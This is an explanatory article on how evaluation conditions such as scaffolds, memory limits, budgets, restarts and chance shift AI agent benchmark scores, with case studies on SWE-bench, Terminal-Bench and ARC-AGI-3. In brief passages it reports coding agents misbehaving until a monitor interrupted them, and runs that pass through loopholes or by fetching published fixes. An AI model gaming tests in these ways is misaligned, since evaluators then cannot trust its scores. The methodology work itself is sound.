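# Controlling test conditions and operator intervention in AI capability evaluations

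## What an evaluator holds fixed, and why

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. In the older form, an evaluator gives a language model a list of questions and counts the correct answers. In an agent evaluation, the model must carry out a task. Software passes the model's output to a computer as commands, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the model finishes or uses up its allowance. The score is usually a success rate over hundreds of tasks. Leaderboards print it next to the model's name, but it also depends on the machine, the instructions, the spending limit and the people in charge. A test condition is anything that can change the result other than the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The protocol is the written plan for setting up, running, scoring and stopping the test.

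### One coding task, from prompt to score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, each built from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had called the function `kernS` on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the program crashed because the function used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and the project's code from before the repair, but not the tests that decide its score. One new test fails on the old code and passes if `kernS` returns the right expression. The task counts as solved only if that test passes and a batch of older tests, which passed before the change, still pass.

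Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation's account of its own runs of the benchmark, covers most of the choices an evaluator makes between giving a model a bug report and judging its fix. The first is which exact version of the model to test, and with it which provider, the company whose servers run the model. Providers may cut the length of text a model can take in or round its weights to save memory, so the same model can have different abilities depending on the provider, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

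Evaluators also fix the sampling settings. A model writes by drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) from a range of likely ones, and the temperature setting controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely one. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort. Evaluators do not always get the settings they request. When Epoch AI accessed an open model through one route, all three effort levels performed the same because the setting never reached the provider correctly. Coding products can hide these settings altogether. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) had to insert a relay between Claude Code and the model to fix the temperature at 1.0.

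Epoch AI's prompt contains the bug report, a description of the code repository, the available tools and the token budget. It also forbids changes to the tests. Without that rule, an agent might fix the bug but rename a function, and it would then fail the hidden tests, which call the old name. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its commands and decides when it stops. Epoch AI uses a simple loop in which the model takes one action, then receives the output and a reminder of its remaining budget. The tools are a command line and two file editors. The budget is 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million that the model re-reads from a cache. An agent that exceeds either limit must submit its code as it stands.

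All this happens inside a container, an isolated, stripped-down Linux system that serves as the sandbox. Epoch AI has run the whole benchmark in 62 minutes on one machine with 32 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. Running more containers at once would be faster, but Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*, the manual for another version of the test, advises against more than 32 because the machine can run out of internal network addresses. A task that fails because of the set-up is a spurious failure and shows nothing about the model. Epoch AI also switches off network access and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human repair.

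Developers use safeguards to keep a model from giving harmful help. Safeguards hardly matter when the task is fixing an algebra bug, but on a hacking task, a blocked request can look just like a lack of skill. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and why. The last factor is the operator, who runs or watches the test and can intervene. Epoch AI's staff leave out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on their machines, and except in pathological cases, they resolve technical errors before publishing a score.

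In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, containers and token limits and re-ran key models on a coding benchmark. Scores rose significantly, although the models hadn't changed. Because Epoch AI made all three upgrades at once, nobody can attribute the rise to any one of them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", which makes its scores a poor guide to the newest models, but the steps of a run are much the same on other coding tests.

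### Three questions that need different conditions

The right settings depend on what the evaluator wants to know. To find out which of two models is better, an evaluator should test both under the same conditions. The maintainers of SWE-bench do this on one of their leaderboards by running every model in the same small scaffold. They do not tune the scaffold for higher scores, and they record each change with a version number. To find out the most a model could do, for instance to judge whether it is dangerous, an evaluator needs the strongest elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, tuning and budget to bring out the model's full ability. For its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and provider. A buyer who wants to know how a product will behave in use needs tests that match the conditions of that use.

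| Condition | Which model is better? | What could it do at most? | How does the product behave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and prompt | The same for both | The best found for this model | Those that ship with the product |
| Budget | Equal | Large enough that more would not help | What customers normally spend |
| Attempts per task | Equal | Several, if a real user could pick out the good one | Usually one |
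| Network access | The same, often off | On where the task calls for it, with checks for cheating | As in use |
| Safeguards | In the same state | Off, if the developer permits it | On |

Network access shows how the columns conflict. Banning it stops an agent from downloading the published SymPy repair and makes the comparison fair. But working programmers have internet access, so a score obtained without it may understate what the agent can do in their work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls a blanket ban inappropriate where looking things up is part of the task, and recommends that evaluators who test on the live web record what the agent retrieves.

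A shared scaffold has a similar drawback. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a score of 33% for the model DeepSeek R1-0528 with the tools that Epoch AI then used for every model, while the model's developer reported 57.6% with another scaffold. Some models often could not call the common tools, and each such run counted as a failure. The lower score is fair for ranking the model under those tools, but it is a bad estimate of the most the model can do. A common scaffold can also favor some models over others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that switching to a different common scaffold can reverse the models' order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends testing the same models in several scaffolds when the evaluator wants to measure the model itself. When the evaluator is testing a finished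 product, the scaffold is part of what is measured.

During elicitation, an evaluator who adjusts the prompt until the score on a set of tasks stops rising has partly fitted the prompt to those tasks. The International Network suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the rest, which the evaluator should not look at beforehand.

### Help, repair, stop and restart

A protocol sets the test conditions before a run starts. An intervention is any human act that affects the run after it has started, and there are four kinds.

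Help gives the agent something it would otherwise have had to supply itself, such as a hint, a correction or a decision. The score then measures the agent and its helper together, and usually overstates what the agent can do alone. Even brief help may matter. *Wink* (2026) covers 10,554 runs in which an automatic monitor, rather than a person, caught a coding agent misbehaving and interrupted it. Another model judged that the agent had recovered after a single interruption in about 91% of cases. The count includes only interrupted runs, so it does not show how many agents would have recovered alone. Evaluators also cannot easily subtract the effect of help from a score afterwards. As *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) explains, an intervention changes the agent's later actions, the environment it meets and the occasions for further intervention.

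In a repair, an operator fixes a problem in the set-up, such as a lost connection or a faulty test, without intervening in the agent's work. A good repair removes a spurious failure. But an evaluator who looks for faults only in failed runs can only raise the score, because runs that passed through a loophole still count as passes. The International Network advises reading failed transcripts in particular, but it also asks for scans for cheating, which can lower the score. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) recommends that reports keep the original score and print the correction rules and corrected outcomes beside it.

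Stopping a run means ending it before the agent has finished or spent its budget, perhaps because the agent is stuck, costs too much or has begun to do something dangerous. The resulting bias depends on how the evaluator scores stopped runs. Suppose an agent solves 350 of 500 tasks and an operator stops 20 of the others midway. The score is 70% if the evaluator counts those 20 as failures, and 72.9% (350 of 480) if the evaluator drops them. The 70% is too low if some of the 20 would have succeeded, and the 72.9% is right only if the stopped runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest. Their rate may well differ, because an operator who stops hopeless runs removes likely failures, while one who stops an agent for breaking into a system may be removing its most capable runs.

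A restart discards a run and begins again. This restores a fair attempt after a machine crash, but if the operator restarts because the run is going badly, the agent gets a second try. If an agent solves a certain task half the time and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in two tries 75% of the time, and in both tries 25% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats success in one attempt, success with retries and success in every attempt as different questions. If a report does not mention its restarts, readers cannot tell which of these questions it answers.

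### How far a score moves by chance

Individual runs vary a great deal. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. An average over many tasks is steadier, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to work out how much. He treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole pool, is

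SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 66% to 74%. The squared standard errors of two independent runs add, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.0205² + 0.0205²) = 0.029, or about 2.9 points. Two models that score near 70% must therefore differ by almost 6 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level.

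To make a comparison more precise without adding tasks, Miller recommends giving both models the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so part of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, the standard error of 2.9 points falls to about 2. Miller also points out that the formula assumes independent tasks. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from a single project, Django, and if such tasks tend to succeed or fail together, the true error is larger than the formula gives. In a reading test with many questions on each passage, Miller found the true error to be three times the simple estimate.

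Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary when the tasks stay the same, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Of the 57 evaluation tools that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, only 22.8% quantify the uncertainty of a score.

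All these figures describe variation due to chance alone, before any difference in set-up. Repeating the test doesn't remove the effect of a set-up difference. For example, thirty-six runs in a container with a broken tool give a precise estimate only of how the model performs when that tool is broken.

### Why question sets hid much of this

For years the common tests were static question sets, which have few conditions to get wrong. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions, and an evaluator chooses little beyond the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and the provider. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, since the standard error with 198 questions is about 3 points. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores agreed closely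 with its independent ones. One exception was an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the developer claimed 65% and Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that evaluation settings explained the gap but could not confirm this, since evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

A question set also gives an operator almost nothing to do, because the model receives one text and returns another. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) called such sets "broad but shallow" and listed agent evaluations as a separate technique. Agent evaluations depend more on the setup around the model. In Epoch AI's comparison on SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

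In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to feedback. An agent's action changes the state of the computer, the scaffold selects what the model will read about that change, and the agent's next action depends on that selection. If the scaffold leaves out a file at step 10, the agent can fail at step 200 as a result. Longer runs also allow more time for things to go wrong. The *LongHorizon-Harness* team allowed five hours for each attempt at a command-line task, which is long enough for a server to refuse requests, a process to run out of memory or an operator to lose patience. Such faults are easy to miss because, according to Zhao and colleagues, they can appear as small shifts in a score where ordinary software would report an error.

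Written guidance on evaluating agents is still being developed. The International Network excludes agent evaluations from its document but expects many of the practices it describes to carry over. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, covers agent systems and was open for comment until March 2026. Direct measurements of single conditions are more recent, and include Anthropic's experiment with the memory and processor limits of the containers in which agents work.

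## Memory and processor limits: Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment

Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks for an agent working at a command line, such as compiling a program, training a small model or cracking a password. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with its own recommended processor capacity and memory. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up the benchmark on its own machines, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to how the company's machines enforced the recommendations, and measures how much such settings can change a score.

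### Why a brief spike kills a container

Container software has separate settings for the guaranteed memory allocation, which the machine reserves for the container, and the hard limit, above which the system kills it. Anthropic's machines used the task's recommendation for both, so if a task recommended 4 GB, the system killed the container as soon as it needed more. The official leaderboard ran on another provider's machines, which let a container exceed its allocation temporarily. A container that reaches its processor limit only slows down, though it can still run out of time.

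Coding agents are especially prone to such kills because their memory use is uneven. For *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled memory every second while agents worked on 144 coding tasks with no limits. The agent software needed about 185 MB. Nearly everything above that came from the commands the agent ran, such as test suites and package installations, in bursts of one or two seconds. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB against an average of 264 MB. Reserving the peak for every container wastes most of the machine's memory and limits a 128 GB machine to 32 to 64 containers. But if the limit is set near the average, a burst gets the container killed and the agent loses all its work so far.

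### Six settings, one model

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations (1x) to no cap.

| Setting | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, not significant (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

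The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect. Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate did not rise significantly. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the killed runs would have failed anyway.

Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by only a further 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The other 2 points or more must come from runs that would have finished at 3x without a recorded crash but with a wrong result. Anthropic attributes these extra successes to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. The tasks that improved included `compile-compcert` and `rstan-to-pystan`.

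The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are uncertain. If Anthropic used an ordinary two-sided test, a rise of about 2 points with p = 0.40 implies a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. With the same error, the rise of almost 4 points between 3x and no cap is about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Anthropic quotes no p-value for that rise. The total effect of 6 points is well supported, but the claim that something new begins at 3x is weaker, because a gradual rise across all the settings would also fit these numbers.

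The extra successes have a second possible explanation. When memory runs out, the system sometimes kills a single process, such as a compiler, and leaves the container running. The agent then sees a failed command, and the run may end as an ordinary failure. Some of the gain above 3x could therefore come from avoiding spurious failures that the error count missed.

### How a limit favours one strategy

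In the task `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing Python's standard data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. Both strategies can work under a generous limit. Under a tight one, two models that are equally good at the statistics can get different scores because one tends to install packages and the other doesn't. Anthropic considers both strategies legitimate things to test, but points out that readers can't tell which one the test rewarded if a score is reported without the resource setting.

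The example also shows that "infrastructure error" can be a misleading label, since the agent's own decision used up the memory. Benchmarks vary in how they treat such cases. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimisation, scores a run as normal if the agent caused the memory kill, and excludes only runs interrupted by outside failures. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) repeats runs after a container crash, which could give a wasteful agent another try. *AgentSLABench* (2026) sets a budget for processor, memory, time and network use in each task, and one of its metrics rewards success only within that budget. This suits a buyer who will run the agent on small machines, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should avoid limits that rule out a workable strategy.

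### A smaller effect on SWE-bench, and an unmeasured one

To see whether the effect was limited to Terminal-Bench, Anthropic varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 attempts at each. Scores rose with every increase in memory, but at 5x they were only 1.54 percentage points higher than at 1x, or about 35 extra successes in 2,270 attempts. The smaller effect makes sense because most SWE-bench repairs need little memory. Anthropic also repeated the main finding with other Claude models, where the effect had the same direction but varied in size. It believes that other developers' models behave similarly, but has not tested them rigorously.

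Anthropic noticed two other influences on the results but did not measure them. Time limits mattered in some configurations, and pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. Waiting for replies counts against a fixed time limit, so an agent that calls the model 200 times loses ten minutes if each reply takes three seconds longer. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, but outside evaluators can't easily do so. Anthropic therefore suggests running public benchmarks at several times and on several days.

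Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect of the time limit in *Benchmarks as Software* by giving agents up to 32 times the standard time on Terminal-Bench. At the standard limit, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time, and the share ranged from 18% with Google's scaffold to 68% with Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's common scaffold. With the longer limit, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5, so most of Codex's apparent advantage was speed. When so many attempts end at the time limit, slow replies could plausibly change scores too, but Buchanan and colleagues did not vary the delay, so the size of the time-of-day effect remains unknown.

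### A floor and a ceiling

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify, for each task, a guaranteed resource floor and a higher ceiling at which the system kills the container. The evaluator should choose the ceiling so that scores at the floor and ceiling differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a 3x ceiling removed about two thirds of the infrastructure errors without significantly changing the score. According to Buchanan and colleagues, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the day of the post, it reported the model's score with a 1x floor and this 3x ceiling, from 5 to 15 attempts per task in staggered batches.

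Separating the two values is an obvious improvement because it lets a container survive a spike in memory use without giving it unlimited memory. The rule for choosing the ceiling is less convincing, because fewer runs mean more noise, which makes it easier for a high ceiling to pass. With a standard error of 2.3 points, a gain must reach about 4.5 points to count as significant, so Anthropic's test could easily have missed a real gain of 3 points. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable gain, say 1 point, and require enough runs to rule out anything larger.

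The right ceiling may also differ between models. A model that often installs heavy packages could gain more between 1x and 3x than the Claude model in the experiment did. Memory above the floor is also available only if the machine has some to spare. If memory use spikes in many containers on one machine at once, some may not get the memory they need, and the result then depends on what else the operator was running.

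### Testing the 3-point rule

Anthropic also advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps under 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. This is because scores varied by almost 2 points across the moderate resource settings, in addition to the 1 to 2 points that simple confidence intervals already span.

On a Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard reproduced by Snorkel AI, a company that builds datasets and benchmarks, the top entry scored 84.7% and the ninth 78.4%. Adjacent entries among these nine were at most 2 points apart, so under the 3-point rule none of their ranks is secure. Chance alone supports nearly the same conclusion, because the first and third entries each have a 95% margin of error of 2.1 points, which makes the margin on the difference between them about 3 points.

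The rule is therefore too lenient for entries from unmatched machines. On this leaderboard, chance alone can produce a gap of 3 points, and moderate differences in resources can add almost 2, so the threshold should be about 5. If one evaluator enforced the recommendations strictly and the other set no cap, the machines could account for even a 6-point gap. When two evaluators have matched their settings, most of the allowance for machines is unnecessary, but the 3 points for chance still apply. Chance matters even more on SWE-bench, where it can produce a gap of almost 6 points between two single runs, compared with the 1.54 points Anthropic found for memory.

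### Outside evidence and later versions

No outside team appears to have repeated the full memory experiment. The nearest evidence comes from repairs to the benchmark. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, altered the environments of all 89 tasks and reported that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 52.4% to 57.9%. This 5.5-point gain is close to Anthropic's 6 points, but only some of the changes concerned resources. Buchanan and colleagues describe one change that reduced the number of processor cores visible to a task so that it no longer ran out of memory, and another that installed a program whose absence had crashed the agent.

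In May 2026 the maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 tasks. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of these had resource limits too low for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. The task writers had based the limits on their own usage, and some had left almost no margin. The maintainers raised the limits that were too low to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading program needed.

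The revision changed some scores substantially, with the largest gain, 12.1 points, going to Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's scaffold. But memory explains little of the change. Buchanan and colleagues attribute about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks to five tasks whose main fault was in the grading. Memory was the only thing changed in just two tasks, where average success across all agents rose from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%. Success on a password-cracking task that received both more memory and more time rose from 75.0% to 86.7%. The ranking of the 19 agents changed little, with none moving more than three places. These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the maintainers raised a few limits modestly and never removed the cap. They suggest that faulty grading distorted version 2.0 more than tight memory limits did.

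Version 4.0 followed in August 2026. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by a reviewer of the benchmark, reports that some tasks in version 3.0 had failed because the budget did not cover the work. For the new version, the maintainers adopted Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that do not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach. This limit should also reduce the effect of slow replies. Any later change to an agent's resources requires new runs, so that nobody compares scores from different limits. The maintainers also removed 8 tasks and repaired 19 others, so a comparison with version 3.0 cannot isolate the effect of the new limits.

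The people behind these changes overlap with those behind the original experiment. Gian Segato wrote Anthropic's post, devised the calibration method and ran the calibration for version 4.0. Buchanan led the work on version 2.1, and her paper lists Anthropic among its supporters. Anthropic also helps pay for the leaderboard, along with its competitors OpenAI, Z.ai and SpaceX AI. The evidence for the resource effect comes mainly from one developer's tests of its own models. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the 3-point rule also casts doubt on Anthropic's own narrow leads.

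Machines still vary in how strictly they enforce memory limits. Terminal-Bench runs in a program called Harbor. According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, an evaluator can treat a task's memory figure as a reservation, a ceiling or both. A task can declare only one figure, so its author cannot specify a ceiling separate from the reservation, and choosing both recreates the strict 1x setting that caused Anthropic's crashes. If the evaluator chooses nothing, the provider's default applies. At Sail Research, which rents out sandboxes, the default ceiling is 256 GiB even if the task asks for much less. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), the prompt stated that agents had 8 GB of memory, but the sandbox did not enforce that limit.

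Published methods often omit the details readers need to check memory and processor limits. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models and agents, covers a later revision of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.1. It states that each task gets three attempts and that errors and timeouts score zero, but not how much memory or processor capacity the agents had or what happened to a container that exceeded its limit.

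## One model, two scaffolds: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Changing the scaffold can move a score much more than changing the memory limit. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, published two sets of results for the model on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in a scaffold called the Standard harness and 99.9% in one called the Provider Adapter harness. The model and games were the same in both cases, but the scaffolds differed in how much the model could remember from one move to the next.

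### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the game waits until the player acts. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experiment. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar objects so that the games would test reasoning rather than knowledge. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and holds back 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models.

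The score depends on how few actions the model needs. If a fairly efficient human tester completes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 therefore earns 25%. A cap limits the reward for unusually short solutions, and later levels carry more weight. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but pressing a button again to relearn what it does lowers the score.

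### What each scaffold lets the model keep

A reasoning model writes reasoning that customers usually cannot read, then a visible reply. In the Standard harness, only the reply is carried over to the next move. ARC Prize tells the model to win, to answer with an action, and that "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The model must decide what to write down, and it gets no tools. ARC Prize accepts the action as free text or in a structured format, so a model that is bad at tool calls should not score much lower because of it.

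The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a developer has built for its own models. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so the model can continue.

OpenAI had argued for both features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, which had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that Sol worked out each game afresh at every move because the scaffold had discarded its reasoning. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is about 42 screens at one character per cell. With both features on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to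 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives scores only for the two settings together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Twelve runs of one model

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each scaffold.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
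| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The headline figures are the best run in each scaffold, at different effort settings. The gap is 35.9 points with maximum effort in both scaffolds and 80.5 points with low effort in both. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, but chance cannot explain gaps this large. With 55 games, the standard error of the 62.7% score is at most about 6.5 points, and the 35.9-point gap is more than five times the standard error of the difference. The six Provider Adapter scores are too close together to show which effort level is best.

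In the Standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize does not explain this, and it could be due to chance, since the difference is only about twice its standard error. But with no private reasoning, the model has to think in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness does not keep. If so, a Standard score depends partly on whether a model reasons privately or in its reply.

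Where both scaffolds solved the same game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs, which had the better results, also used 49% fewer tokens. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 cap per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. According to the notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, only systems that cost less than that appear there. The post on Astra does not explain the exception. The overrun does not affect the comparison between the two scaffolds, but if ARC Prize held earlier models to the cap, comparing Astra with them mixes a difference in budget with a difference in ability.

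### What OpenAI claimed

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, includes the claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its results table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold with two settings changed, and adds that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The scores for the other models come from ARC Prize's common scaffold. Sorting the numbers by scaffold shows what is missing:

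| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The step from 7.8% to 99.9% is 92.1 points. Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points in the Standard harness, and changing Astra's scaffold adds the other 37.2. This split depends on the order of the steps. Moving Sol to the Provider Adapter first and then replacing it with Astra could give quite different shares, but calculating them requires Sol's score with that adapter, which is missing. Sol's 38.3% from July cannot replace it because that score comes from the public games. ARC Prize's April paper calls those games materially easier than the hidden ones, while its later testing policy calls them harder.

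The mixed comparison still spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the technology news site's own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the scaffolds. But the headline understates the model's contribution, since Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol and twice as high as Opus 5 in the Standard harness. OpenAI's claim of saturation is true of Astra with OpenAI's memory features, but the table greatly exaggerates the model's lead over the others. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a narrow format.

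### The case for each scaffold

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it gives every developer's model the same information through the same interface. It also expects a future general intelligence to manage without special help. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it barred all scaffolds from its official leaderboard. Its evidence came from researchers it had hired to build scaffolds while they could see only three of the public games. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the model stayed at 0.0% on yet another. ARC Prize concluded that such scaffolds contain strategies people devised for particular games.

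According to the website Noqta, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, distinguishes scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from general settings open to every customer. OpenAI's settings are general, since retained reasoning and compaction contain nothing about the games. Astra's gain also extended across nearly the whole hidden set, which a trick for a few games could not achieve.

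OpenAI objects that the Standard harness discards the model's earlier reasoning, although OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning in view and keeps it in its products. Customers of those products don't encounter the condition that the harness creates. A model from another developer that writes more of its plan in the visible reply would be affected less. Measuring the difference would require running each developer's leading model in both scaffolds, and ARC Prize now plans to report both. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, has published an early, self-reported score of 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own scaffold. If that score comes from the public games, it is weak evidence, because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

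A developer's own scaffold has the opposite problem. If one company's model scores 99% with that company's memory features and a rival scores 90% with its own, the difference could come from the models or from the quality of the summaries. The Standard harness reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. ARC Prize concedes that a model may use its own tools behind the developer's interface, where outsiders can't see them, and expects the best scaffold ideas to move there. A developer could then raise its Standard score without changing the model's weights.

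Which score describes "the model" depends on whether remembering is part of the ability under test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* proposes that a score supports a claim about a model only if the scaffold leaves to the model every decision the benchmark is meant to measure. The paper's own benchmark, a data-collection task, initially failed this condition. Its scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, and its grading program checked the form of the answer without comparing it with the true data. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left the decisions to the models and graded against the true data, the scores of eight models ranged from zero to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1.

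ARC Prize says its games measure exploring, building a model of the game, choosing goals and planning. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of building a model, which is a reason to use the Standard harness. But the human testers had no scratch pad and could remember what they had been thinking. In that respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test, and ARC Prize used it for its finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%, while its 99.9% is better compared with the human results.

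### When the ranking reverses

The gap between Astra's scores is unusually large, but scaffolds matter on other benchmarks too. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the shared scaffold SEAL and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to leaderboard figures collected by Zhang and colleagues. The top six models' scores in SEAL spanned only 4.9 points, about half the gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. Different teams produced the scores, so conditions other than the scaffold may have contributed to that gap.

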